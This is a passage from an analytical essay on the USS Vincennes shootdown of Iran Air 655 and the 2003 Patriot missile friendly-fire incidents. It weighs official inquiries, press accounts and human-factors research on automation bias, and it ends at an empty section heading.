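The account explains some of the crew's memories rather well. One operator remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, although the tapes recorded it at 8,400. He also remembered it descending between 25 and 20 miles, and said he had reported this on a voice circuit without giving a track number. Two other men remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the A-6's 448. The airliner's highest recorded speed was 385 knots.

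But those two men associated the high speeds with an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the only recorded altitude for the A-6 is 11,900 feet. Its track disappeared from the Vincennes's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it. To reach 7,800 feet by then, the A-6 would have had to descend at more than 6,000 feet a minute, and there is no record that it did.

Dotterway tried to settle the matter statistically by checking 18 altitudes remembered by 12 crew members against the tapes. The remembered altitudes tended to fall over time, but the correlation was only −0.49 (−1 would be a straight falling line). She then removed the memories that roughly matched the tapes and two others that seemed out of place. The remaining nine had a correlation of −0.84, which she took as strong evidence that crew members had been reading the data of a second, descending aircraft.

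This method comes close to assuming its conclusion. Removing the memories that fit a climb makes a descending pattern more likely among the remaining ones, whatever caused those memories. The result also depends heavily on the one memory of 12,000 feet, without which the correlation among the other eight weakens to about −0.46. Dotterway acknowledged that the witnesses may have remembered wrongly and that the investigators may have put some events in the wrong order. Fogarty's report often did not record which display a witness had been reading.

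More seriously, the account does not explain the reports that reached Rogers just before he fired. The tactical information coordinator, who made them, remembered noticing the track number change to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. He therefore had less reason than anyone to look up the old number. The A-6's track was also no longer in the system by 0653:40Z at the latest, a few seconds before he began reporting a descent, so no console could have shown him its data.

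Rogers or one of his two main advisers, whose console records are lost, may also have looked at track 4474 while it was available. The reused number may therefore have led people to share a false altitude and speed at about 0652Z, and made them readier to believe that the aircraft was descending. It cannot have caused the identification as an F-14, because the supervisor announced that identification a minute before the Manchester sent the A-6's track.

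### Did Aegis work "as designed"?

If the phrase means that Aegis met its specification, the official answer is largely right. The main unresolved question is why the alert rules produced no alert.

The phrase is much less convincing if it means that the design suited a crowded strait. The range gate stayed near the airfield because the designers had left the operator to move it. The large screens omitted altitude, and the computer could change the number people used for an aircraft without alerting them. None of these was a malfunction, but each made it easier to draw a false conclusion from an accurate measurement. People did make the wrong identification, as the explanation under test requires, but they made it using displays that were part of the same system.

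This is also a reason not to conclude too much from Fogarty's remark that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied on the computer's information alone. In battle Rogers depended on spoken reports, partly because his screen could not display the one figure that would have shown the aircraft was not descending.

### Disputes over the official account

Other critics have asked why the ship was so close to Iran. A fuller release of the US Department of Defense report includes the finding that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle. Yet at 0649Z and 0651Z, after the shooting had begun, its crew sent warnings on the military distress frequency that described the ship as operating in international waters. The Reagan administration publicly said the same.

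According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), Vice President George Bush told the United Nations that Iranian vessels had attacked a neutral ship and then the Vincennes. Fogarty's findings are less definite about the neutral ship. On the morning of 3 July, the crew of the Montgomery heard Iranian boats questioning merchant ships and then heard five to seven explosions, but no merchant ship asked for help.

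The ship's position reduced the time the crew had to correct their mistake, though it does not explain why they mistook Flight 655 for an F-14. The Vincennes detected the plane almost as soon as it left the runway, but Crowe conceded that operating close to an airfield could severely erode the advantages of a long-range radar. He blamed geography, but the Navy had chosen to send the ship there. He defended that choice, arguing that an Aegis cruiser was the best protection against Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles.

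Rogers's handling of the gunboats is also disputed. His defenders point out that he asked permission before opening fire. His superior first told him to make sure the boats were not leaving, and his crew replied that they were approaching. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards his ships. Crist and Crowe found he had acted reasonably. Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, disagreed, writing in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that the Vincennes had shown little restraint in the weeks before the shootdown.

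Carlson's ship tracked the same aircraft as the Vincennes, using the same data link and its own radar. One observer remembered that at about 0653Z there was growing excitement and yelling in its combat information centre about a commercial aircraft. Carlson decided the aircraft was not a threat and turned his attention to the Iranian patrol plane. His position was easier than Rogers's, since the airliner was passing his ship rather than flying towards it and he was not exchanging fire with gunboats. Still, trained sailors were able to reach the right conclusion in time from the available data.

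The separate inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization found that the airliner had no means of receiving most of the warnings. This undermined another part of the Navy's defence, that the pilots had ignored repeated warnings. Fogarty had already recommended more specific wording for the warnings. Crist rejected this only because the command in the Gulf had by then issued a revised warning that he considered adequate.

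The most far-reaching accusations came in July 1992 from a joint investigation by Newsweek and ABC News. According to a summary by IRE, an American association of investigative journalists, Newsweek concluded that the official explanation was a lie and that the Navy had been fighting a secret war with Iran. Senator Sam Nunn called for an investigation. The Pentagon then acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters for at least part of the incident, and said the ship had been carrying out defence manoeuvres.

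Crowe angrily denied approving a cover-up. Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that he had already refuted a major claim against him, which was that US forces had secretly seized several Iranian vessels besides the minelayer Iran Ajr. The Pentagon's admission confirmed that the government's 1988 statements about the ship's position were wrong. It did not show that anyone had altered the tapes, and it did not change the evidence about the misidentification.

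### Research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affected crews on ships as complex as the Vincennes, and consider a psychological profile for the people who served on them. Crist went further and proposed building measures of human performance into battle simulations to show how crews behaved when overloaded. Fogarty also suggested training crews with live missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, with civil transponder codes, close to simulated attackers.

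The main result was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that the Office of Naval Research began in 1990. Its researchers worked on training and displays, and tested Navy officers in simulated combat information centres, where the officers had little time to assess ambiguous aircraft.

Their prototype display addressed several of the problems on the Vincennes. It plotted each aircraft's altitude against its range, so an officer could see whether it had been climbing or descending. It also listed the evidence for and against a track being a threat, and the assumptions each interpretation required. Contrary evidence therefore stayed on the screen, whereas on the Vincennes someone had shouted once, across a noisy room, that the aircraft might be commercial.

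The researchers reported that, in simulator trials, officers with the prototype picked out more of the important contacts early, asked fewer clarifying questions and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results were encouraging, but a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a first battle, and acting more often against real threats does not show that officers would fire on fewer airliners by mistake.

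The Navy adopted a method called team dimensional training. After an exercise, a leader guides the crew in reviewing its performance, including how its members passed on information, corrected one another's errors and took the initiative. A Vincennes crew trained this way might have been quicker to challenge the report that the aircraft was descending.

Dotterway thought the Navy had given stress too much weight. In her view, the crew's main failure was that it did not realise it was dealing with two aircraft, because the ship's organisation lacked the feedback that would have exposed the confusion. Her evidence for the second aircraft's role is weak, but her point about feedback does not depend on it. The range gate and the large screens would have misled a calm crew just as much.

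## How did Patriot classify two friendly aircraft as missiles?

The crew of the Vincennes had to work out what kind of aircraft Aegis was tracking, whereas Patriot's computer classifies targets automatically. It showed its operators a British Tornado in March 2003 and an American F/A-18 in April as incoming missiles. Investigators published a fairly full explanation of the Tornado's misclassification, but none of the F/A-18's.

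Much less has been published about the Patriot shootdowns than about the Vincennes. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary covers the shootdowns in about a page. The Ministry of Defence published six pages on the Tornado. US Central Command, which had overall command of the war, released a summary of its F/A-18 investigation, and the fullest descriptions of it come from the press.

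### How a battery labels a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, an engagement control station, up to sixteen launchers, a power vehicle and antenna masts for communications. The control station is a compartment on the back of a truck, where two soldiers sit side by side at their own screens. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Dallas television station, described one pair in which the tactical control officer has to make quick decisions, while an assistant selects a track with a joystick to start checking whether it is friendly.

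According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Patriot's computer calculates each object's altitude, speed and trajectory, then displays its classification as an icon. To see the measurements, operators have to open a separate display, which Riggs called "track amplification data". It would show them whether a supposed missile was flying as slowly as an aircraft.

A battalion consists of several batteries. Its command centre, the Information and Coordination Central, compares the batteries' tracks and can order a launch. A data link between the centre and each battery normally carries IFF codes, a wider picture of the airspace and identifications made by other systems, such as AWACS radar aircraft. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, an MIT master's thesis (McCarthy, 2013), describes how much a battery loses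 without this link.

Patriot began as an anti-aircraft weapon. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A jet that the computer labelled as an aircraft would therefore probably have flown past safely, even if its transponder had failed.

The computer also assesses how much of a threat a track poses. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so the computer can use its path to estimate roughly where it came from and where it will land. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles but left another six alone because of where the computer predicted they would fall, a Central Command spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. A wrong track can therefore make an aircraft look like a missile and also place its predicted impact on the battery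 or nearby troops.

The published criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile are vague. The Ministry of Defence said that Patriot uses the track's flight profile and "other characteristics", including the lack of an IFF reply. It did not give limits for speed, height or angle of descent, or say how long a track must meet them. Even less has been published about how the computer recognises a ballistic missile.

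According to the Ministry, the anti-radiation criteria were "very broad" because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF Board of Inquiry, whose findings the Ministry summarised, thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Any test that has to cover very different missiles risks covering some aircraft too. Suppose one missile flies slowly and descends gently, while another flies fast and dives steeply. A test with one range for speed and one for angle, each wide enough to cover both missiles, will also accept a slow object in a steep dive, which resembles neither. Patriot's actual test may work differently.

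### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Before the engines started, ground crew checked its Mode IV transponder and found it working. They followed the usual procedure, which did not include checking the other modes. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft neither reported ZG710 nor logged a fault.

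Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission. The transponder may therefore have failed long before the Tornado came near the Patriot battery. McCarthy suggested that the Rapier unit might have been faulty, failed to query the aircraft, or failed to notice that it did not reply. He also noted that the published reports mention no check by an air traffic controller or an AWACS crew, which could have revealed a transponder fault in time to act on it.

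The navigator checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times, and the Board ruled out the possibility that he had turned the transponder off. The crew did not know the transponder had failed, so they had no reason to follow the procedures for a failed transponder. The Board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

ZG710 had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit it. McCarthy described the approach as a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the airfield and then dives towards the runway. The Ministry mentioned only a descent. The Board concluded that the aircraft's flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile when the descent began.

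The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide, got no answer to a Mode IV query, and launched. The Board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. The track therefore probably matched a missile's only briefly.

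The Tornado's route also contributed. The Board found that the crew had followed the published speeds and heights for a return to the base, contrary to an early claim, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, that the aircraft had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft returning to Kuwait. The people who wrote those procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach, and following the procedures put the Tornado on a path that the computer classified as an attack.

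The battery also had very little outside help. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought this might have made it harder to obtain the Mode I codes. According to McCarthy, the data link normally delivers these codes, and without it the crew would have had to get them from another source and type them in.

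Once the symbol appeared, the crew probably had too little time to ask headquarters by radio. But headquarters could have used the radio earlier to send the codes or tell the crew to narrow the missile criteria. McCarthy claims that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand. He worked largely from the published investigations, which do not mention this option, so it is unclear whether this battery allowed it.

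The US and British inquiries differed in emphasis. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF Board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the missing communications and the route. The Board's account is more convincing because, although a working transponder would have saved the aircraft, a failed one does not by itself make a jet resemble a missile. Mode IV performed very poorly throughout the war, yet the Tornado is the only aircraft that a Patriot crew is known to have shot down as an anti-radiation missile.

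Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had criticised Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, argued in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) that the British findings left a basic question open. He said the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound, or more than 2,000 feet per second. A minute before impact, a HARM would be 120,000 to 140,000 feet away. The Tornado could have been flying at only about 800 feet per second, so it would have been 50,000 to 70,000 feet away. The computer had therefore labelled a subsonic aircraft as a supersonic missile.

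Postol's distances assume that the crew fired as soon as they could, which the Ministry did not state. But his point about speed holds no matter when they fired. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, similarly argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that a system built to shoot down aircraft should be able to tell them from much faster missiles.

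The breadth of the criteria may partly explain the errors. If the worldwide list included slow weapons, or if the test gave speed little weight, Patriot could have classified a subsonic jet as a missile without any malfunction. This cannot be confirmed without the classified criteria.

### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over Iraq. Nathan White was flying the second one. In his last email home, he had named Patriot missiles as one of his main worries (UPI, 2003).

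According to the official sequence reported by The Washington Post, one Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. The centre ordered the launch of two interceptors.

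Whether the operators' confidence was justified depends on how likely the batteries were to make the same error. Suppose each battery mislabelled one jet in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both would then mislabel the same jet only about once in a million times, so their agreement would be strong evidence of a missile. But the batteries used the same kind of radar and software and exchanged tracks. If a shared fault produced the label, the second battery would tend to repeat the first's mistake, and its report would add very little evidence. The Central Command summary did not explain how any of the three had come to identify a missile, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how independent the reports were.

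Riggs, relying on unnamed sources, described what the operators saw. The icon indicated that several batteries were tracking a ballistic missile. The computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the position of Echo Battery, the battery that fired. The track did not resemble any of the false tracks the crews had seen before. The command centre's screens also showed a second object, labelled "unknown", which was White's flight leader in the other F/A-18.

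An officer at the centre then ordered Echo Battery to set its launchers to "operate". According to Riggs, this started a sequence that automatically launched two missiles before anyone could check the track's speed. White's father said in interviews that his son reported by radio seeing two missiles launch and tried to evade them, but they reached him in less than ten seconds.

That last detail comes from NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial, rewritten copy of a news story. It also quotes the Central Command summary's finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", though the summary evidently did not explain which procedures. If the quotation is accurate, the explanation under test fits the F/A-18 less well than the Tornado, because in the F/A-18 case the steps between classification and launch also went wrong.

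Riggs's sources said that the other F/A-18's symbol suddenly changed from "unknown" to a ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south. Alpha Battery had orders to launch, but it had more time, and its officers held fire to examine the flight data. The jet returned safely to its carrier.

Riggs had spent weeks with the battalion, but he left Echo Battery before the shootdown, and his sources weren't always right or consistent. He reported in one place that the Tornado had appeared on the radar as a cruise missile and in another as a ballistic missile, while the RAF Board found that it had appeared as an anti-radiation missile. His account of the F/A-18 gives useful details that officials never published, but it needs more caution than the official sequence of events.

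### The F-16

In the third incident, a day or two after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003). The pilot fired a HARM anti-radar missile, which destroyed the radar dish but injured nobody. Riggs was with the soldiers on the ground, who at first thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire.

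The F-16 pilot correctly recognised the signal as coming from an air-defence radar, but he mistook the radar for an Iraqi one. With the Tornado and the F/A-18, the error was that Patriot classified the aircraft as missiles. Tighter missile criteria might have saved the Tornado, but they would not have helped the F-16 pilot identify whose radar was tracking him. He needed reliable information about where friendly batteries were, or some way of recognising their signals.

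The Patriot battery may have made an identification error of its own. According to Government Executive, its crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and the system mistook the F-16 for an enemy. It is unclear whether the battery would have fired. The missile that hit it was an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon that another battery had just mistaken the Tornado for.

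### Identification and data links

The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that Mode IV's poor record had never led to a lasting repair. It estimated that the radars of the about 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very rare failure was therefore likely to occur somewhere.

According to an Army briefing on lessons from the war, which Government Executive obtained, electronic identification had failed in earlier tests and exercises when so many radars queried aircraft at once that the transponders became overloaded and stopped answering. This problem gets worse as more batteries and aircraft crowd into the same area. The briefing described electronic identification as having "low reliability" and recommended relying more on procedures, such as setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft.

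It is uncertain how much this mattered in White's case. The press accounts of the Central Command summary do not mention whether his transponder received or answered a query. The Defense Science Board described Mode IV as a general shortfall behind the incidents but did not link a particular failure to his aircraft.

A dead transponder matters less if another radar has already identified the aircraft. An AWACS crew might know that a track is a returning Tornado. This helps a Patriot crew only if the AWACS track reaches the battery and software matches it to the battery's own track of the same aircraft. This matching, called correlation, is difficult because the two radars measure with different errors, from different places and at slightly different times. If it fails, one aircraft may appear as two, with the friendly label on one and the missile label on the other.

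The Board concluded that the links, the ability to correlate tracks and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there". A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion, and even that was sometimes weak. In this respect Patriot was worse off than the Vincennes, whose computer had matched the two track numbers for Flight 655 to one aircraft.

These problems dated back to at least the early 1990s, when joint tests exposed communication failures in air defence, Coyle told Government Executive. In a 1995 report, he attributed part of the trouble to services and weapons using different message formats, terminology and correlation methods. Regulations may have been another obstacle. The Center for Naval Analyses briefed the Defense Science Board on limits in Defense Department rules on track correlation.

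### The spurious tracks

Before the invasion, Patriot crews were already seeing false missiles on their screens. At a camp in Kuwait, Riggs was watching soldiers concentrate on the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

Riggs described two faults. Sometimes the computer labelled a real aircraft as a ballistic missile. More often it displayed a missile where there was nothing, which the Army called a "spurious" track. Commanders and soldiers said they had seen nothing like these tracks before they came to Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for practice, and the crews struggled to tell them from real missiles. A soldier in the control station of the battery that shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war said afterwards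 that he had wondered whether it was real.

According to an internal document that the Army posted on a website by mistake, a Patriot battery in Jordan had experienced false missile tracks before the invasion, and nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. This supports at least Riggs's claim that false tracks occurred, without relying on his unnamed sources.

The tracks continued after White's death. Riggs's sources said that the next day Echo Battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, while the battery was out of contact with its command centre. The battery had authority to fire, but its officers held fire because they no longer trusted the display and believed the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft.

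### Did overlapping radars cause the shootdowns?

Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that the false tracks arose when one battery picked up a signal sent by another. A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. The pulse travels at the speed of light and has to go out and back, so each microsecond of delay represents 150 metres of distance. If the signal came from another battery, the delay doesn't measure the distance to anything, and the computer may place an object in empty sky.

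Such an object could also seem to move. If the false delay shrank by 6.7 microseconds every second, the object would appear to approach at about 1,000 metres per second, as fast as an Iraqi missile. According to Postol, the computer then linked false targets like this to real aircraft nearby, and the crews concluded that the aircraft were missiles.

John Pike, the director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, also blamed the number of radars. He argued that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. But in his remarks to Riggs he described a somewhat different fault, in which each radar reported its own track and the computer could not sort out the results. This failure of correlation can happen even if every radar measures accurately. Coyle blamed the software in general.

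The official explanation fits the Tornado case better. The Board found that the aircraft's flight profile met the missile criteria, which explains both the label and when it appeared. Postol's theory doesn't fit the label as well, because the false tracks Riggs saw were ballistic missiles and the Tornado was labelled a different kind of missile. Conflicting tracks from other batteries are also unlikely to have confused the battery's computer in the way Pike described, because the battery had no data link. Stray radar signals could still have reached it through the air, but the Board's findings don't depend on them.

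Postol objected that the Board's findings might rest on weak evidence. He inferred from the British report that the battery's data recorder had not been running, which would mean there was no reliable record of what the crew saw or whether they queried the Tornado properly. McCarthy wrote that the battery was equipped with a recorder, but this does not establish whether it worked. The Ministry mentioned data from the Tornado's recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, but no recording from the battery. It stated that the battery's Mode IV interrogator was working throughout, but did not explain how the investigators knew.

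Postol's theory is harder to dismiss in the case of the F/A-18, because there is no competing official explanation. A jet returning home does not normally follow the arc of a ballistic missile, and broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles cannot explain why the computer classified it as a ballistic missile. Something probably distorted the track or attached the wrong data to it. The false tracks in the same battalion show that its equipment could make such errors.

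Postol also claimed that two of the Patriot missiles had made large course corrections to reach the jets. He took this as evidence of a second fault, in the missiles' homing, because they had locked on to aircraft flying very different paths from their supposed targets. If he is right about the corrections, they also support his first argument, because an interceptor aimed at the aircraft's true track should not have needed them. But he didn't say in the interview what data he had used, and the official summaries don't mention any corrections.

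In Riggs's account, however, two jets were in the air and the command centre's screens showed two objects, a missile and an unknown. A false track should have appeared as a third object, unless the computer had merged it with one of the jets. The second jet's symbol later changed from "unknown" to "missile", which suggests that the computer was relabelling tracks of real aircraft. Either bad data from other radars or a fault in the classification software could have caused this.

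Crowding is also harder to establish than Pike implied. The Defense Science Board counted up to 62 American and allied Patriot units. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives 54, in eight countries. Neither source gives the distances between batteries, so we can't tell from them whether the radars near Karbala were close enough to interfere with one another. The Army also said it had since improved the software for "identification, classification and correlation", which suggests that it had found weaknesses there, though it did not mention interference.

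The recordings that might have settled the question do not seem to exist. According to Riggs, none of the data recorders in White's case were working, because they often broke down and spares were scarce. The Defense Science Board, which had access to classified material, wrote that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Postol's theory therefore remains a possible explanation for the F/A-18, though the Tornado case can be explained without it.

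## Why did the Patriot crews act on the computer's classification?

The US Army Research Laboratory studied this question in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air-defence school. Vane asked for the study because of the rate of fratricide. Of the US Patriot units' 11 engagements during the war, nine were against Iraqi missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Vane was concerned about what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation". In an email he asked how a crew could become vigilant at the right time after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

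### The Patriot Vigilance project

John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the study, which became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that his team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the official inquiries, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. He does not mention interviewing the crews that had fired.

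Vane wanted to know how the Army's air-defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. He did not want another step-by-step reconstruction, because the inquiries had already produced those. The team's findings therefore explain the conditions the crews worked in better than what a particular operator was thinking when the missile symbol appeared.

Hawley also began with a theory, having warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls that a senior specialist on the Army's inquiry told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. A prediction made 11 years early deserves more weight than an explanation made afterwards, but an investigator who has long expected a kind of failure may also find it too readily. Most of the documents he used are classified,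 so outsiders cannot check his reading of them.

### How crews learned to trust the label

Hawley's team traced the shootdowns to what it called "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers had automated tasks without considering how this would change the operators' job, and left the operators to handle whatever the computer could not. Hardly anyone had worked out which tasks remained, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the crew and computer would be together.

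Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. One of the main contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for defending against nuclear missiles. Safeguard had to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, where far more traffic can be mistaken for a missile. The automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement other than halting it.

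When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews first faced ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for an operator to manage each step of an engagement. Patriot appeared to do well against them, although critics such as Postol disputed this. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, which people attributed to classification errors in automatic mode. Since no aircraft had been lost, the reports did little to reduce confidence in the system. Hawley says the air-defence branch came to value "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

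Before the invasion, a series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot's automated engagement logic could misclassify tracks. Later software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and operator training and written procedures did not reflect the test results. Users still believed that the computer would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Developers kept looking for technical fixes, including more use of artificial intelligence, and relied on the untested assumption that operators would make up for the remaining errors.

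Hawley does not say how many tests there were or how often the computer was wrong, so we cannot tell how much risk the Army knowingly accepted. But the tests show that a misclassification could have been foreseen.

He also reviewed the assessments the Army had produced since the mid-1980s under MANPRINT, its programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. Evaluators had concentrated on matters such as controls, displays and symbols, even as the operator's job changed from working the system by hand to supervising it. When tests exposed problems with human performance, officials often dismissed them as training issues to fix later, and never fixed most of them. The assessments did not mention the Vincennes, although specialists in human error had discussed it widely.

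Their training made it harder for crews to question the computer's classification. The Army taught them to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up and move a battery, through repeated drills. Crews that performed the drills well counted as ready for combat, but the drills gave them little practice with ambiguous tracks. The Army's board of inquiry criticised this approach and considered Patriot "too lethal" for soldiers whose training had gone no further than this.

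The crews were also inexperienced. After 1991 the Army had cut operators' training and required less experience of them. Its usual staffing practices put newcomers in key positions at the batteries' control stations and the battalion command centres, the two places where someone might have caught an error.

According to Hawley, all this created the conditions for automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports or recommends. It can lead operators to miss signs of an error because they monitor the system less carefully, and to accept its recommendations without weighing them. Hawley put little of the blame on the operators, who had largely done what the Army had taught them to do.

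### Does automation bias explain both shootdowns?

The theory fits the Tornado fairly well. The crew made the only check their procedures are known to have required, for a Mode IV reply, and launched when none came. Postol's argument implies that the aircraft's speed, which was available on a separate display, might have exposed the mistake. A crew that believed the computer could not mistake a jet for a missile would have had little reason to check the speed. But no published account mentions whether anyone did, and the crew's own explanation has never been made public.

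The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to explain, because commanders had already become more cautious by then. Hawley reports that after the loss of the Tornado they had batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently so they could take a second look at each target. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, and the tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's view, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

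This account supports Riggs, whose unnamed sources described a similar sequence in 2004. It may also be what US Central Command meant when it reportedly found that someone had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. The official sequence in The Washington Post, in which the command centre ordered the launch, fits this account only if the investigators treated the order to get ready as an order to fire.

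If Hawley is right, the F/A-18 was shot down because the director misunderstood which mode the batteries were in, not simply because people accepted what the computer told them. He had not yet decided to shoot, and the standby arrangement existed because his superiors no longer fully trusted the system. Warning operators against trusting automation too much would not have prevented his mistake, but practice with the new arrangement might have, as might a design that made preparing a launcher and permitting it to fire separate steps.

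Hawley adds that the false track was "later attributable to radar electromagnetic interference". He writes that there was no missile, and that when the interceptor's seeker searched for one, it found White's jet instead. This strengthens Postol's theory considerably, since Hawley's team had read documents from the classified inquiries. It also fits Postol's claim that the interceptors changed course sharply. But Hawley does not say who traced the track to interference or how, or explain why Riggs's sources described no third object on the command centre's screens. And in 2007 he had written that the F/A-18 itself was misclassified.

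### Was there time to think?

The Defense Science Board reached conclusions similar to Hawley's. It named Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as one of three main shortfalls behind the incidents, along with Mode IV and poor data sharing. A heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic protocol and operators trained to trust it, but friendly flights over Iraq outnumbered missiles by thousands to one.

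That ratio affects how much a crew should trust a missile label, as it does with a missing transponder reply. If US Patriot units had faced 200 missiles and made the same two mistakes, 99 per cent of their targets would have been missiles, compared with 82 per cent in Iraq. Firing without question would then have been far less dangerous, even with the same software and crews.

The Board wanted operators to have more control over what a battery did, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. Hawley quotes two unclassified extracts from the Board's full report, one recommending a move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and the other recommending training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

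The main argument against this is that missiles leave too little time for a person to deliberate. A crew that trusts the computer too little may decide too late, which can also get people killed. In Iraq, commanders feared chemical warheads and wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude, which shortened the time available. Hawley accepts much of this argument, writing that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for operators to control directly, and that a mass attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every step.

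Sources disagree on how much time the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence put it at about a minute, while Hawley says less than 10 seconds. Neither explains its figure, and they may have been measuring different things, such as the time until the supposed missile would arrive and the time in which an interceptor could still reach it. In a minute, a crew could open another display and compare the track's speed with a missile's, but in 10 seconds even an experienced operator could barely do that and would have no time to consult anyone.

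Even the shorter figure does little to justify how the Army ran Patriot. Nine missiles in 30 days did not amount to a mass attack. Before any missile appeared, programmers could have narrowed the classification criteria, designers could have put a track's speed on the main screen, and instructors could have shown crews what a misclassified jet looks like. If anything, a crew with 10 seconds to act needs such preparation more than a crew with a minute.

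Lack of time is a much stronger argument against requiring approval from a distant headquarters. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for the engagement. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles and thought it had effectively taken Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody learned how the rule would have affected the defence against them. The Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot launch when he wrote in 2017.

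A harder objection to the Board's remedy, from Hawley's own work, is that people are bad at supervising machines. They struggle to stay alert for hours while nothing happens, and when something does happen, they need time to work out what is going on. In 2004 his team had recommended making soldiers the real decision-makers, but by 2017 he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still wanted the Army to use automation, but selectively, and with highly trained crews who had learned from experience when to trust the computer.

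### What the Army changed

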